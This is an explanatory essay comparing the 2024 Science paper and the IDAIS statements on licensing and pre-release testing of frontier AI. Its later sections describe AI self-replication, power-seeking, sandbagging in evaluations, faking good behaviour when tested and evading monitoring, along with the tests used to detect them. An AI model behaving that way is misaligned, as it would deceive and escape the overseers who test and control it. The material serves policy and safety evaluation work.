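# Government testing before release as a condition for licensing frontier AI: the 2024 Science paper and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

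## The documents and the idea of a licence before release

Some AI policy proposals would require a company to get a licence from a public authority before releasing one of the most capable AI models. Some would also require a licence before training the model. Many countries already license medicines and nuclear power stations. From 2023 on, senior scientists from China and the West proposed this idea, or something close to it, in joint documents addressed to governments. The main texts, none of which binds any state, are a May 2024 paper in *Science* and the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings that began in October 2023.

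### The *Science* paper

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme risks they expect from future AI systems and propose a plan of research and regulation. They call the text a "short consensus paper", and it has 25 authors. The first two, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The others include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's first Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; and the late Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics.

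*Science* published the paper on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for the second AI Safety Summit. *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a University of Oxford press release from the same day, describes it as the first time such a large, international group of experts has agreed on policy priorities. The paper is an argument about policy and contains no new experiments. The journal ran it as a Policy Forum, according to Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* The authors' disclosures show that one advises Google DeepMind, another took a post there after the group had finished the manuscript, and two co-founded AI companies.

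Bengio, Hinton and colleagues circulated the first version of the *Science* paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, in October 2023. It had 24 authors, and Trevor Darrell of Berkeley joined later. That draft already urged governments to be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems. The *Science* version added the demand that developers prove their systems safe.

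### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the first IDAIS meeting at Ditchley Park near Oxford. It took place on 18–20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. Nineteen people signed the statement, which the participants released on 31 October, just before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

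The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, now supports the series. It takes no funding from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the non-profit FAR.AI's page on the meetings. That page covers the first four dialogues, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth.

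| Meeting | Date | Hosts and partners | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | 18–20 October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Registration, audits and red lines |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Five red lines for AI development |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good; proof of safety before release |
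| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and loss of control |
| London | 2026 (Tsinghua's report: 3 June) | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Most of the signatories are academics, but some work for companies or public bodies. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic and Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed in Venice. For Shanghai, IDAIS lists a co-founder of the developer StepFun and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute. The signatures do not commit the signatories' employers or any government. AGORA,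 a database of AI laws and policies, labels the Beijing and Venice statements "enacted", although the only body that enacted them was IDAIS itself.

The organisers try to reach people with power. According to FAR.AI's announcement *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the Beijing group spent its second day with senior Chinese officials and company heads, and officials, in the organisers' words, "expressed enthusiasm". In Venice the scientists presented their text to policymakers and to Mary Robinson, the former President of Ireland. The Shanghai meeting took place alongside China's World AI Conference, and *Special Edition*, the Concordia AI newsletter's issue about that conference, calls the result the "Shanghai Consensus".

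In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels compares these efforts with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 and helped prepare several arms-control treaties. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a neutral observer. His comparison is still a fair reminder that unofficial texts can matter if governments later negotiate something binding.

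The agreement between the *Science* paper and the IDAIS statements is weak evidence of consensus in the field at large, because the groups behind them overlap. All four IDAIS convenors co-wrote the paper, and Hinton, Hadfield, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Xue Lan of Tsinghua also appear in both groups. The wording of the statements is also less settled than printed texts suggest. EIN Presswire's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) announced the Venice statement on 16 September 2024, but two versions are in circulation. In the version Gardels prints, safety research funding should grow to a third of AI research and development; in AGORA's copy of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), it should reach "a significant fraction". The sentence on approval before release is the same in both.

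### Terms

Frontier models are the few most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model's developer is the company or body that trains it and decides whether to release it. Developers often run a model inside their own organisation before any public release, which is called internal use. Some publish a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. A model published this way is said to have open weights, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

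A pre-deployment test examines a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before users get it. The tester may be the developer, a third-party auditor, or a government evaluator such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A third-party auditor is a private or academic body that is independent of the developer and checks its models or claims. Whoever runs the test, the model may be able to tell it from real use (evaluation awareness) and may then behave differently.

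A red line is a capability or behaviour that an AI system must never have or show. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing text, lists five:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- taking actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction
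- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing any of the other lines

An early-warning threshold is a capability level below a red line, and a model that reaches it faces stricter checks. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence and falsifiable claims, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

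A gate is a point where a model may not proceed until someone with the power to refuse agrees. A developer's own safety committee can be a gate. A licence is a gate created by law. It is a public authority's permission, without which training or releasing a model is unlawful. A standstill duty is weaker because it forbids release only until the authority decides or a deadline passes. An authority that misses the deadline loses its chance to object.

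### From notification to a revocable licence

Russell complained in the University of Oxford release that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do. A sandwich shop can also illustrate five arrangements that people often confuse when they discuss AI testing.

1. Notification. The developer tells a public authority that a model exists or is coming. The owner of a new shop sends the council a form with her name, address and opening date, and the council has no power to turn the form down.
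2. Government testing. The developer lets the authority examine the model. The owner invites an inspector to swab the kitchen before opening day. He writes to her about what he found, and she opens on the day she had planned.
3. Third-party audit. An independent body does the examining and reports on it. A supermarket that wants to stock the sandwiches asks for a certificate from a private food-safety firm.
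4. Approval before release. The developer must wait for a yes. The owner may not let customers in until a building inspector has signed off the fire exits, and once he has signed, his part is over.
5. A revocable licence. The permission carries conditions and the authority can take it back. If the owner also sells wine, her licence fixes the hours, and the council can withdraw it after repeated trouble.

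Notification, testing and audit give a government information, but it can stop a release only if releases require its approval or a licence it can revoke. Even if a developer promises to hold a model back until the government's test results are in, the developer still decides whether to release it and can change its mind.

Audit does not quite fit on this scale, because it changes who examines the model without adding any power. A law could make the auditor's signature a condition of release, but the audit would then become a form of approval, given by a private body. Withdrawal raises a problem specific to AI. An authority can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's servers, but withdrawing a licence for open weights has little effect once people have downloaded them.

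The documents contain requests at nearly every level of strictness. The Ditchley and Beijing texts call for compulsory registration, and the Ditchley and Venice texts call for independent audits. The Venice text also includes approval by experts as an option, and the *Science* paper refers to licensing. Quoting only one of these can make the scientists sound much milder or much stricter than they are.

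### Why the authors look to medicines, aircraft and nuclear power

Bengio and colleagues cite pharmaceuticals, finance and nuclear energy as evidence that societies need government oversight of risky technologies and can make it work. They take a method from aviation, medical devices and defence software, where companies write safety cases, so the people who know the product best carry the burden of proof. They want this for AI partly because they doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to test frontier models reliably on their own. According to the University of Oxford release, the US AI Safety Institute (as CAISI was then called) had 10 million dollars a year, compared with 6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. The comparison is crude, since the FDA oversees a vast range of existing products and the institute had only a few models to examine, but the institute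 was plainly small for a would-be regulator.

The same authors say that AI goes beyond other technologies in four ways. It may act and develop ideas autonomously, which no drug does. A model may also be able to do more some months after a test than it could during it, since people quickly adapted GPT-4, which had no autonomy of its own, to browse the web and to design and run chemistry experiments. AI may progress explosively, and in 2024 they estimated that technology companies had the cash to scale up the latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times. It may behave adversarially, for instance by faking good conduct under evaluation. And the damage may be irreversible if a system copies itself across servers around the world and people lose control of it. Explosive progress and irreversible damage strengthen the case for making a licensing decision before release, because a later one may come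 too late, but autonomy and adversarial behaviour make the tests behind that decision less reliable.

### Gatekeepers or advisers

After the Ditchley meeting, Russell said that if developers cannot demonstrate safety, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop" (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). This amounts to requiring a licence. The texts he signed are more guarded. The Ditchley statement calls for developers to satisfy regulators (the Chinese version speaks of obtaining their approval), the Venice statement says that states "could" require experts to approve a safety case, and the *Science* paper asks governments to "be prepared" to license. This wording leaves unclear whether government evaluators could block a release or only advise on it. A government that wanted them to be able to block releases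 would need at least a legal power to refuse, a rule for which models need permission, enough access and staff to judge those models, and evidence that would survive a developer's challenge.

In September 2026 six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures that has no formal enforcement mechanism. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), a bdnews24 report, describes an open letter of 13 October in which scientists from 34 countries responded that voluntary commitments are insufficient. Hinton and Bengio signed it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not, and he has argued that recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The signatories ask for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for models capable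 of cyberattacks, and for independent oversight of such models, but the published account does not mention them asking for a licence.

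## Who tests and who decides in each document

A rule about releasing AI models has to say who examines the model, who judges whether the results are good enough, and who can stop the developer if they are not. These jobs can fall to different bodies. For a sandwich shop, a private laboratory might analyse the swabs, a council officer might judge the results, and closing the shop might take a court order. The documents assign the three jobs differently, and some leave one unassigned. Much of the difference comes from a few verbs and from whether the text names anyone after the words "demonstrate to".

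### 2023: two texts in one month

The Ditchley signatories recommended that, before deploying a system, developers demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that it will not cross red lines (IDAIS, 2023). For the most advanced models, developers would also have to demonstrate this during training. Regulators would decide whether the developer had shown enough.

The sentence appears among recommendations for domestic regulation, so the signatories probably had a legal duty in mind. The Chinese version's reference to approval supports this reading. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the sentence in the same words. On the scale from notification to licence, it belongs at approval before release. It comes close to a licence because the signatories also wanted governments to make developers shut down any system that crosses a red line. But they did not use the word "licence" or explain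 whether a developer would have to stop training while regulators decided.

The signatories wanted independent auditors to check both the safety of the model and the developer's information security, so regulators would not have to run the tests themselves. Developers would also have to send the authorities their risk assessments and their predictions of how a system would behave in outside evaluations and after release. The signatories gave no reason for requesting predictions, but one may be that regulators could learn about the developer as well as the model by comparing the predictions with the results. For example, a developer might predict that its model cannot find software flaws, and an auditor might then watch it find twenty.

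The same text would require anyone who builds, sells or uses a model above a set level of capability to register it, even if the model is an open-source copy or an adapted version. Read literally, this would include a hospital that downloaded and adapted such a model. This part requires only notification, which the signatories wanted so that governments could see risks they currently miss.

In the October 2023 draft of the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed that regulators get access to advanced systems before deployment and test them for dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves or breaking into computers. This part of the draft provides for government testing but does not explain what a regulator could do about an ordinary frontier model that did badly. Licensing comes later in the draft and covers far fewer models. Governments "must be prepared to license" the development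 of exceptionally capable future systems, such as models that could circumvent human control.

According to the list of Ditchley signatories on the IDAIS site, six people put their names to both texts: Bengio, Yao, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang, Song and Gillian Hadfield. Within one month they backed one system in which auditors test and regulators judge the results, and another in which regulators test but no one is specified as the judge for most models. They were probably not drafting either text as a statute, rather than changing their minds within the month, which is a reason to be cautious about reading a trend into later changes of wording.

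### Beijing: powers to intervene, but no named judge

The signatories of the IDAIS Beijing statement of March 2024 wanted countries to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability or computing power. They said registration should give governments a view of the most advanced AI within their borders and "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

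The levers make this more than notification, because a government could use them to act against a registered model, much as a council can close a dirty kitchen. But the developer would not need permission before releasing the model, just as the kitchen's owner does not need it before opening. The signatories did not specify the levers. If a government could refuse or withdraw a registration, and running an unregistered model were illegal, registration would in effect be a licence. The wording allows this, but the signatories did not ask for it.

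The Beijing signatories also placed the onus on developers "to convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". They did not say whom developers must convince, whereas the Ditchley statement required developers to satisfy a regulator. Because the Beijing sentence is in the passage on measurement rather than the one on governance, it could be read as a remark about what counts as good evidence. The signatories probably meant regulators, whom they ask elsewhere to adopt requirements that prevent models from crossing the red lines, but a developer would not have to accept that reading.

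The Beijing text explicitly gives an international audit body the job of judging whether a country's rules are good enough for access to global markets. That body would examine states directly and individual models only indirectly.

### What changed between the draft and *Science*

The licensing clause in the May 2024 *Science* paper is almost unchanged from the draft. Governments still "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and the example is still a system that could circumvent human control. The changes around the clause mostly make it firmer. Bengio and colleagues replaced a requirement that governments be ready to pause development with one that they be ready to halt both development and deployment. They also added a power to restrict the autonomy of such systems in key roles in society, and a sentence telling governments to build these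 capacities now.

The 2024 Science paper drops an earlier passage in which regulators evaluate models before deployment. Instead, it says regulators should require developers to admit external auditors and give them deep access from the start of model development. It also criticises policies for requiring only that companies report the results of voluntary or loosely specified tests shortly before deployment.

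The published paper's passage on safety cases, which is absent from the draft, gives the fullest account of what governments would do. They would set risk thresholds, codify best practices, employ experts and outside auditors to judge safety cases and "conduct independent model evaluations", and make developers liable for safety claims that later turn out to be false. The clause about evaluations could mean that the experts and auditors carry them out, or that governments do so with their own staff. The legal difference is small because the evaluators answer to the government in both cases, but the practical difference is large because a government that runs its own evaluations needs an institute, not just a budget for auditors.

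The authors do not say what happens if the experts find a safety case unconvincing. They want risk assessments to have "enforceable consequences" and developers to deal with the risks of next-generation systems before taking high-risk actions. Both phrases suggest that release would require approval. But the liability clause would work without an approval requirement, since it punishes developers whose claims prove wrong after release. For ordinary frontier models, then, the paper's proposal is somewhere between independent testing and approval before release.

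The licence proposed in the Science paper covers the development of future AI systems, not the models that companies were selling in 2024. The paper does not mention a separate licence for release, although it would let governments halt deployment as well as development. Like the other powers in the same sentence, licensing appears to last only "until adequate protections are ready".

The clause says governments must be prepared to intervene. They therefore need trained staff and legal powers in place beforehand, but development can continue until the condition for intervening is met. This fits the authors' general preference for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. However, they did not name the body that would declare the condition met.

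### Venice: an explicit approval clause with a weak verb

The September 2024 IDAIS statement from Venice contains the most explicit approval clause in these documents, but that clause uses the weakest verb. If a model exceeds an early-warning threshold, states "could require that independent experts approve a developer's safety case" before further training or deployment. The statement uses stronger verbs elsewhere. Developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross red lines, and Gardels prints this sentence with the same verb. States "should mandate" that developers test regularly for concerning capabilities and that third parties audit them before deployment.

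The wording gets weaker as the requirements get stricter. Developers must persuade the authorities, states should require developers to test, and states may require them to wait for approval.

The signatories also softened the "must" by introducing the whole framework as one of three processes that the international community "should consider" setting up. They added that putting the developers' duty into practice will take more scientific consensus on the risks and the red lines, so a developer that wanted to comply in 2024 would have had trouble finding out exactly what to demonstrate.

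The text also gives several groups a role in judging a safety case. Developers demonstrate their case to domestic authorities, the analysis should be one that would convince "the scientific community", and independent experts approve it if a state chooses to require approval. The signatories did not settle whose judgment counts if these groups disagree. For example, the experts might reject the safety case for a model that has passed an early-warning threshold, while the authority finds it persuasive and scientists are evenly split.

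They also did not explain who chooses the experts. If a ministry appoints and pays them, the state keeps indirect control. If the developer picks them from a list of consultants, the arrangement looks more like the supermarket's food-safety certificate, but backed by law. "Independent" presumably means independent of the developer, but it could also mean independent of the government, which would matter a great deal in some countries.

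### Shanghai and London: mandatory tests and delayed releases

The organisers' summary of the July 2025 Shanghai meeting, on the IDAIS site, includes a requirement that developers give assurance of safety. The measures it lists include "mandating rigorous safety evaluations", red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and monitoring before and after release. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, gives a shorter list in *Special Edition* and remarks that much of the content echoes earlier statements. Neither summary names anyone to judge individual models or mentions approval before release, but summaries can easily omit such details, so this is weak evidence about the statement itself. Compulsory evaluations could count on the scale as government testing or third-party audit, depending on who runs them. The organisers' summary also includes an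 international body, but its job is to coordinate standards and verification for the red lines.

The London meeting was held at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news page from the institute where Ya-Qin Zhang is founding dean, carries the full statement in English and in an official Chinese translation. The signatories focused on misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. For cyberattacks, they wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that trigger tests before deployment and a delay in release. They wanted this "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

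Governments set the thresholds in the *Science* paper, while companies help set them in the London document. Involving companies is sensible because developers know their models best, but the obvious danger is that a developer will want a threshold just high enough to exempt its next product.

The word "compact" could mean either a statute that governments negotiate with industry and then pass, or an agreement between governments and companies. The Chinese translation has 法律契约, roughly "legal contract" or "legal covenant", which is closer to an agreement. A statute would bind every developer in the country, including any that would refuse to sign an agreement, and those may be the developers that most need a delay.

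The delay resembles a standstill duty, because the developer waits while others assess the risks and fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit. But the signatories set no deadline and did not say who decides when the wait is over. They described such delays as "not necessarily permanent", which means that some might be. A permanent delay amounts to a refusal, and somebody would need the legal authority to impose it.

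The proposals for biology went further on who tests. They included tiers of oversight modelled on biosafety levels, which classify laboratories by how dangerous the organisms they handle are. The relevant authorities would get early access to systems that might give substantial help with biological misuse, so that developers do not make the important judgements alone. This amounts to government testing and suggests some shared decision-making, but it leaves open whether an authority could refuse a release after its evaluation.

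The scientists had not necessarily dropped the idea of a licence by 2026. They called their cyber measures illustrative and insufficient, and they were addressing attacks they expected within a year, which is less time than a licensing law usually takes.

### The documents side by side

| Document | Who tests | Who judges | What needs approval | Strength of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Third-party auditors | Regulators | Release; also training, for the most advanced models | Should |
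| Draft of the *Science* paper, October 2023 | Regulators | Governments, under a future licence; otherwise open | Development of exceptionally capable future systems | Must be prepared to |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Open; developers supply the evidence | Open | Nothing, but governments can stem distribution and operation | Should |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | External auditors and experts whom governments employ | The same experts for safety cases; governments under a future licence | Development of exceptionally capable future systems | Must be prepared to (license); should (require access for auditors) |
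| Venice, September 2024 | Developers, with third-party auditors checking them | Domestic authorities; possibly independent experts | Further training or release above early-warning thresholds | Must (demonstrate); should (mandate tests); could (require approval) |
| Shanghai, July 2025, in the organisers' summary | Open | Open | Nothing in the summary | Require, mandate |
| London, April 2026 | Authorities, for biology; open for cyber, though states should build the capacity | Open; governments and developers set cyber thresholds together | Nothing, but release waits | Should |

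The demands in the table did not soften steadily from year to year. The Ditchley text is the oldest and most clearly gives the decision to a public body, but the most explicit wording on licensing dates from the same month and was still there when *Science* published the paper in 2024. The documents differ in what needs approval: release and training at Ditchley, development in *Science*, further training or release in Venice, and only the date of release in London. All of them require the developer to produce evidence, or at least submit to tests, before the most dangerous models reach the public.

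### Is the state the gatekeeper?

Summaries of these proposals often describe the state as the gatekeeper. This is fair in the sense that governments would write the rules, since the scientists address governments throughout and want them to compel registration, testing or audits. Several texts, including the Beijing statement and the *Science* paper, also want governments to have the power to stop a dangerous model.

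The documents differ on who decides whether a particular model may be released. Only the Ditchley statement clearly gives regulators that decision for near-future models. The *Science* paper would have governments make it for a class of later systems. The "must" in the Venice statement suggests that the authorities decide, but the approval clause suggests that experts do. Russell's remark that developers who cannot show safety may not build or deploy is a good summary of the Ditchley statement but a poor one of the later documents.

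A government can use private testers without losing control. In Britain, private garages carry out the annual roadworthiness test on older cars, and a car that fails may not normally go back on the road. This works because the government has defined failure in such detail, down to the depth of tread on a tyre, that the mechanic has little to decide. Frontier AI has no comparable standard. An expert who reads a safety case has to weigh incomplete tests against a threat that may never have occurred, and two competent experts could disagree. The less precise the standard, the more power lies with the person who applies it. The *Science* paper addresses this by having governments set the thresholds and employ the experts. The Venice statement leaves much more to the experts.

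### Compromise or doubt

The wording may be careful because the signatories could not have agreed otherwise. More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended the Ditchley meeting and only some of them signed, according to Tsinghua AIR. The reasons are unknown, and an official may decline to sign a statement for reasons unrelated to its content. The *Science* paper provides better evidence that proposals were chosen partly for their acceptability. Bengio and colleagues wanted measures that are "politically feasible despite disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines". They recommended safety cases partly because people who disagree about how advanced AI will become can still accept them, since a developer whose system has limited capabilities can show its safety fairly easily.

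Company signatures do not explain the wording, because it did not soften every time company people signed. None of the Ditchley signatories gave a commercial developer of AI models as a current employer, and that statement made regulators the judges. The head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement, which named no judge. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, and Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice statement, yet it says developers "must demonstrate" their case to domestic authorities.

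The other explanation is that Bengio and colleagues doubted whether states were competent to do the testing. In the 2023 draft, they wrote that governments lacked the institutions to uphold safe practices and that nobody knew how to test the safety of advanced autonomous systems properly, but they still gave the testing to regulators. In the published paper, they acted on this doubt by giving much of the testing to auditors and the burden of proof to developers.

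Doubt about governments' expertise explains who tests, but not why the Venice statement says "could". A government with no machine-learning expertise can still pass a law that forbids a release until qualified outside experts have approved it, if it has the political will. So "could" looks more like a compromise, or a result of writing for several legal systems at once. The signatories expected national frameworks to vary and asked states to recognise each other's. A text for Washington, Brussels and Beijing can hardly name the agency that approves releases, and "could" lets each government choose its own arrangement. Without a record of the drafting, this remains a guess.

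By 2026 the scientists were treating weak state expertise as a problem to fix. In London they asked the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to evaluate frontier systems for cyberattack and biological risks. Governments need this expertise even if auditors run the tests, because somebody still has to judge the safety case. A government that cannot evaluate a model may also be unable to tell a good argument about it from a bad one. It can hire experts, as the *Science* paper proposes, if it can find enough who do not already work for the developers.

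## Which models must pass, and at what stage

A licensing law for AI must specify which models need to be tested and when. A council makes the same two decisions about food inspection when it defines which kitchens count as businesses and chooses whether to inspect them before they open, once a year, or after a customer falls ill. The rule for which AI models count, called the trigger, usually depends on how much computation went into training a model or on what the model can do.

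### Triggers that count computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For most language models, engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text, and by six. Each parameter needs about two operations when the model reads a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

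The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The model in the example is above the EU threshold and well below California's. Besides the first long training run, California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the EU counts other work that improves a model before release, such as generating artificial training data. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

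Compute appeals to legislators because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so a law that licenses training almost has to begin with compute. An authority can also check the developer's figure against electricity bills and records of chip use.

Compute is a poor measure of danger, though, and it is also hard to count. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, describe a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time, so training it took about a tenth of the operations its total size suggests. They also describe Alibaba's Qwen3-max, which has over a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. If it used every parameter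 for every token, its training took at least 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over both thresholds. If it used a tenth of them, the figure is nearer 2.2 × 10²⁵, and California would not count it as a frontier model. An official could not tell which figure is right from those two published numbers alone.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train when a legislature passes the law takes 4 × 10²⁵ a year later and about 10²⁵ after two and a half years. A developer could then match the models the legislators were worried about using a tenth of the threshold. The threshold also leaves out computation used after release, and giving a model tools or more time to work on an answer can make it much more useful.

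### Capability thresholds and the Venice tiers

The alternative is to set the threshold by what a model can do, as the IDAIS (2023) signatories did at Ditchley for registration. In Venice, IDAIS participants worked out a two-tier scheme in which models below the early-warning thresholds need only limited testing and models above them need stronger assurance, including a safety case.

The scheme is a little circular, since the developer has to test a model to find out how much testing it needs. A law could solve this by requiring limited tests for any model above a compute threshold, then using the results to determine which developers must write a safety case. None of the documents sets this out, but Bengio and colleagues do want to spare academic research and small, predictable models, and to concentrate on the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. A dangerous model trained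 with little compute would go untested, so the authority would need the power to bring models below the threshold into the scheme, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

Capability is itself a stand-in for the risk that governments care about. A government could in principle set the threshold in terms of risk directly, for example by forbidding any model that raises the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic by more than one in a million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, compared kinds of threshold in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). It found that risk thresholds measure the right thing but are hard to apply reliably, because nobody can estimate the probabilities well. Thresholds can also start from detailed scenarios of harm, but realistic and complete scenarios are hard to write.

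Developers have not agreed on common thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that their voluntary frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers, how often they require tests, and how much margin they leave between the level a test measures and the threshold. The same model could therefore be over the threshold at one company and under it at another. A licensing authority would have to choose one set of thresholds and defend it against every developer that preferred a different one.

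### Turning the red lines into tests

The five Beijing red lines are the closest these documents come to a common set. In Beijing, the IDAIS signatories said that scientists should find ways to make the lines operational before models came close to crossing them. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI made a substantial attempt at something similar in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. Its red lines mark unacceptable outcomes and its yellow lines are early warnings, much like the thresholds in the Venice statement. The two sets of red lines only partly overlap, but the laboratory's tests give a good idea of what a regulator could measure.

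Cyberattack is the easiest of the five to test. A tester can build a copy of a company's network, give the model a goal and watch how far it gets. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes two such tests. In one, the model had to break into a server and find a hidden string of text. In the other, it had to analyse a weakness and write code to exploit it. Liu and colleagues at the same laboratory later expanded the tests of complete attacks to 32 simulated environments. Somebody still has to decide how large a financial loss is "serious" enough to cross the red line, and estimate what a break-in on a simulated network would have cost a real bank.

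The Beijing wording also leaves out a large part of the danger because it covers only attacks that a system carries out on its own. If a regulator copied it into law, a model that turns a mediocre human hacker into a very good one would not cross the red line. Liu and colleagues call this effect "uplift" and test for it separately.

Self-copying can also be tested in practice. Shanghai AI Lab counts a model as replicating itself if it moves its weights, its application code and the software it needs to another machine, and gets a complete working copy running there without human supervision. Liu and colleagues added a scenario in which the model works under repeated threats of termination. These tests show whether a model can copy itself, but the Beijing red line concerns copying "without explicit human approval and assistance", and a tester who tells a model to copy itself has arguably approved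 it. A regulator would sensibly measure the ability regardless.

The same red line forbids AI systems from improving themselves, which is much harder to define. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that programmers already used AI to write code, collect data and design chips, all of which help them build better AI faster. At some point the human contribution becomes too small to count as assistance, but the Beijing signatories did not say where. Liu and colleagues also study agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) that change their behaviour by adding to their own memory and building new tools. Such an agent may become more capable without anyone retraining the model, and it is unclear whether the red line would treat this as self-improvement.

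Under the red line on weapons, no system should "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The most direct experiment would give two groups of novices the same laboratory tasks, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. This is slow and expensive, so testers often rely on written questions. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the Shanghai framework lists two published question sets for its biological red line, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. A high score is a warning, but it does not show that a novice with the model could grow a virus. The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts current models ahead of PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, so a test that only checks whether a model knows more than an expert no longer provides an early warning.

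Judging whether a model "substantially" increases someone's ability also requires specifying who that person is and what they could do without the model. The Frontier Model Forum finds that developers are converging on help to non-experts as the critical level for biology. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring a model against the tools that people already have, because a model that only offers what they can get cheaply elsewhere adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but the paper acknowledges that if each new model can be slightly more helpful than the last, the small increases can add up to a large one.

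The remaining two lines are hard to test. One forbids AI systems from taking actions that "unduly" increase their power and influence. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to promote her business, and it gains 50,000 followers and requests the password to her advertising account. Both actions increase its influence, and she may have wanted both. A tester can count narrower things, such as how often an agent takes permissions its task does not need or keeps them after the task ends. These counts are useful, but somebody has to write the list of things to count in place of "unduly".

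The wording also concerns what a system does, whereas the lines on cyberattack and self-copying concern what it can do. A regulator can find out in an afternoon whether a model can request a password. Finding out whether it would seize power if it had a real chance is harder. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) breaks the problem into three parts that must occur together: a misaligned motive, the capability to cause harm, and success in evading monitoring. Testers can study each part in a simulation. But by the paper's own account, genuine loss of control would become fully observable only after containment had failed, which is too late for a licensing decision.

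The line on deceiving designers and regulators is even stranger, because a model that crossed it successfully would look to testers exactly like one that had not. Testers can look for smaller signs. Shanghai AI Lab checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure and whether they deliberately underperform in evaluations. Liu and colleagues found that if even 1 to 5 per cent of a model's training examples are flawed, the model can become dishonest in unrelated areas. Finding signs of deception would be strong evidence against a model, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is safe, for reasons that also affect the other tests.

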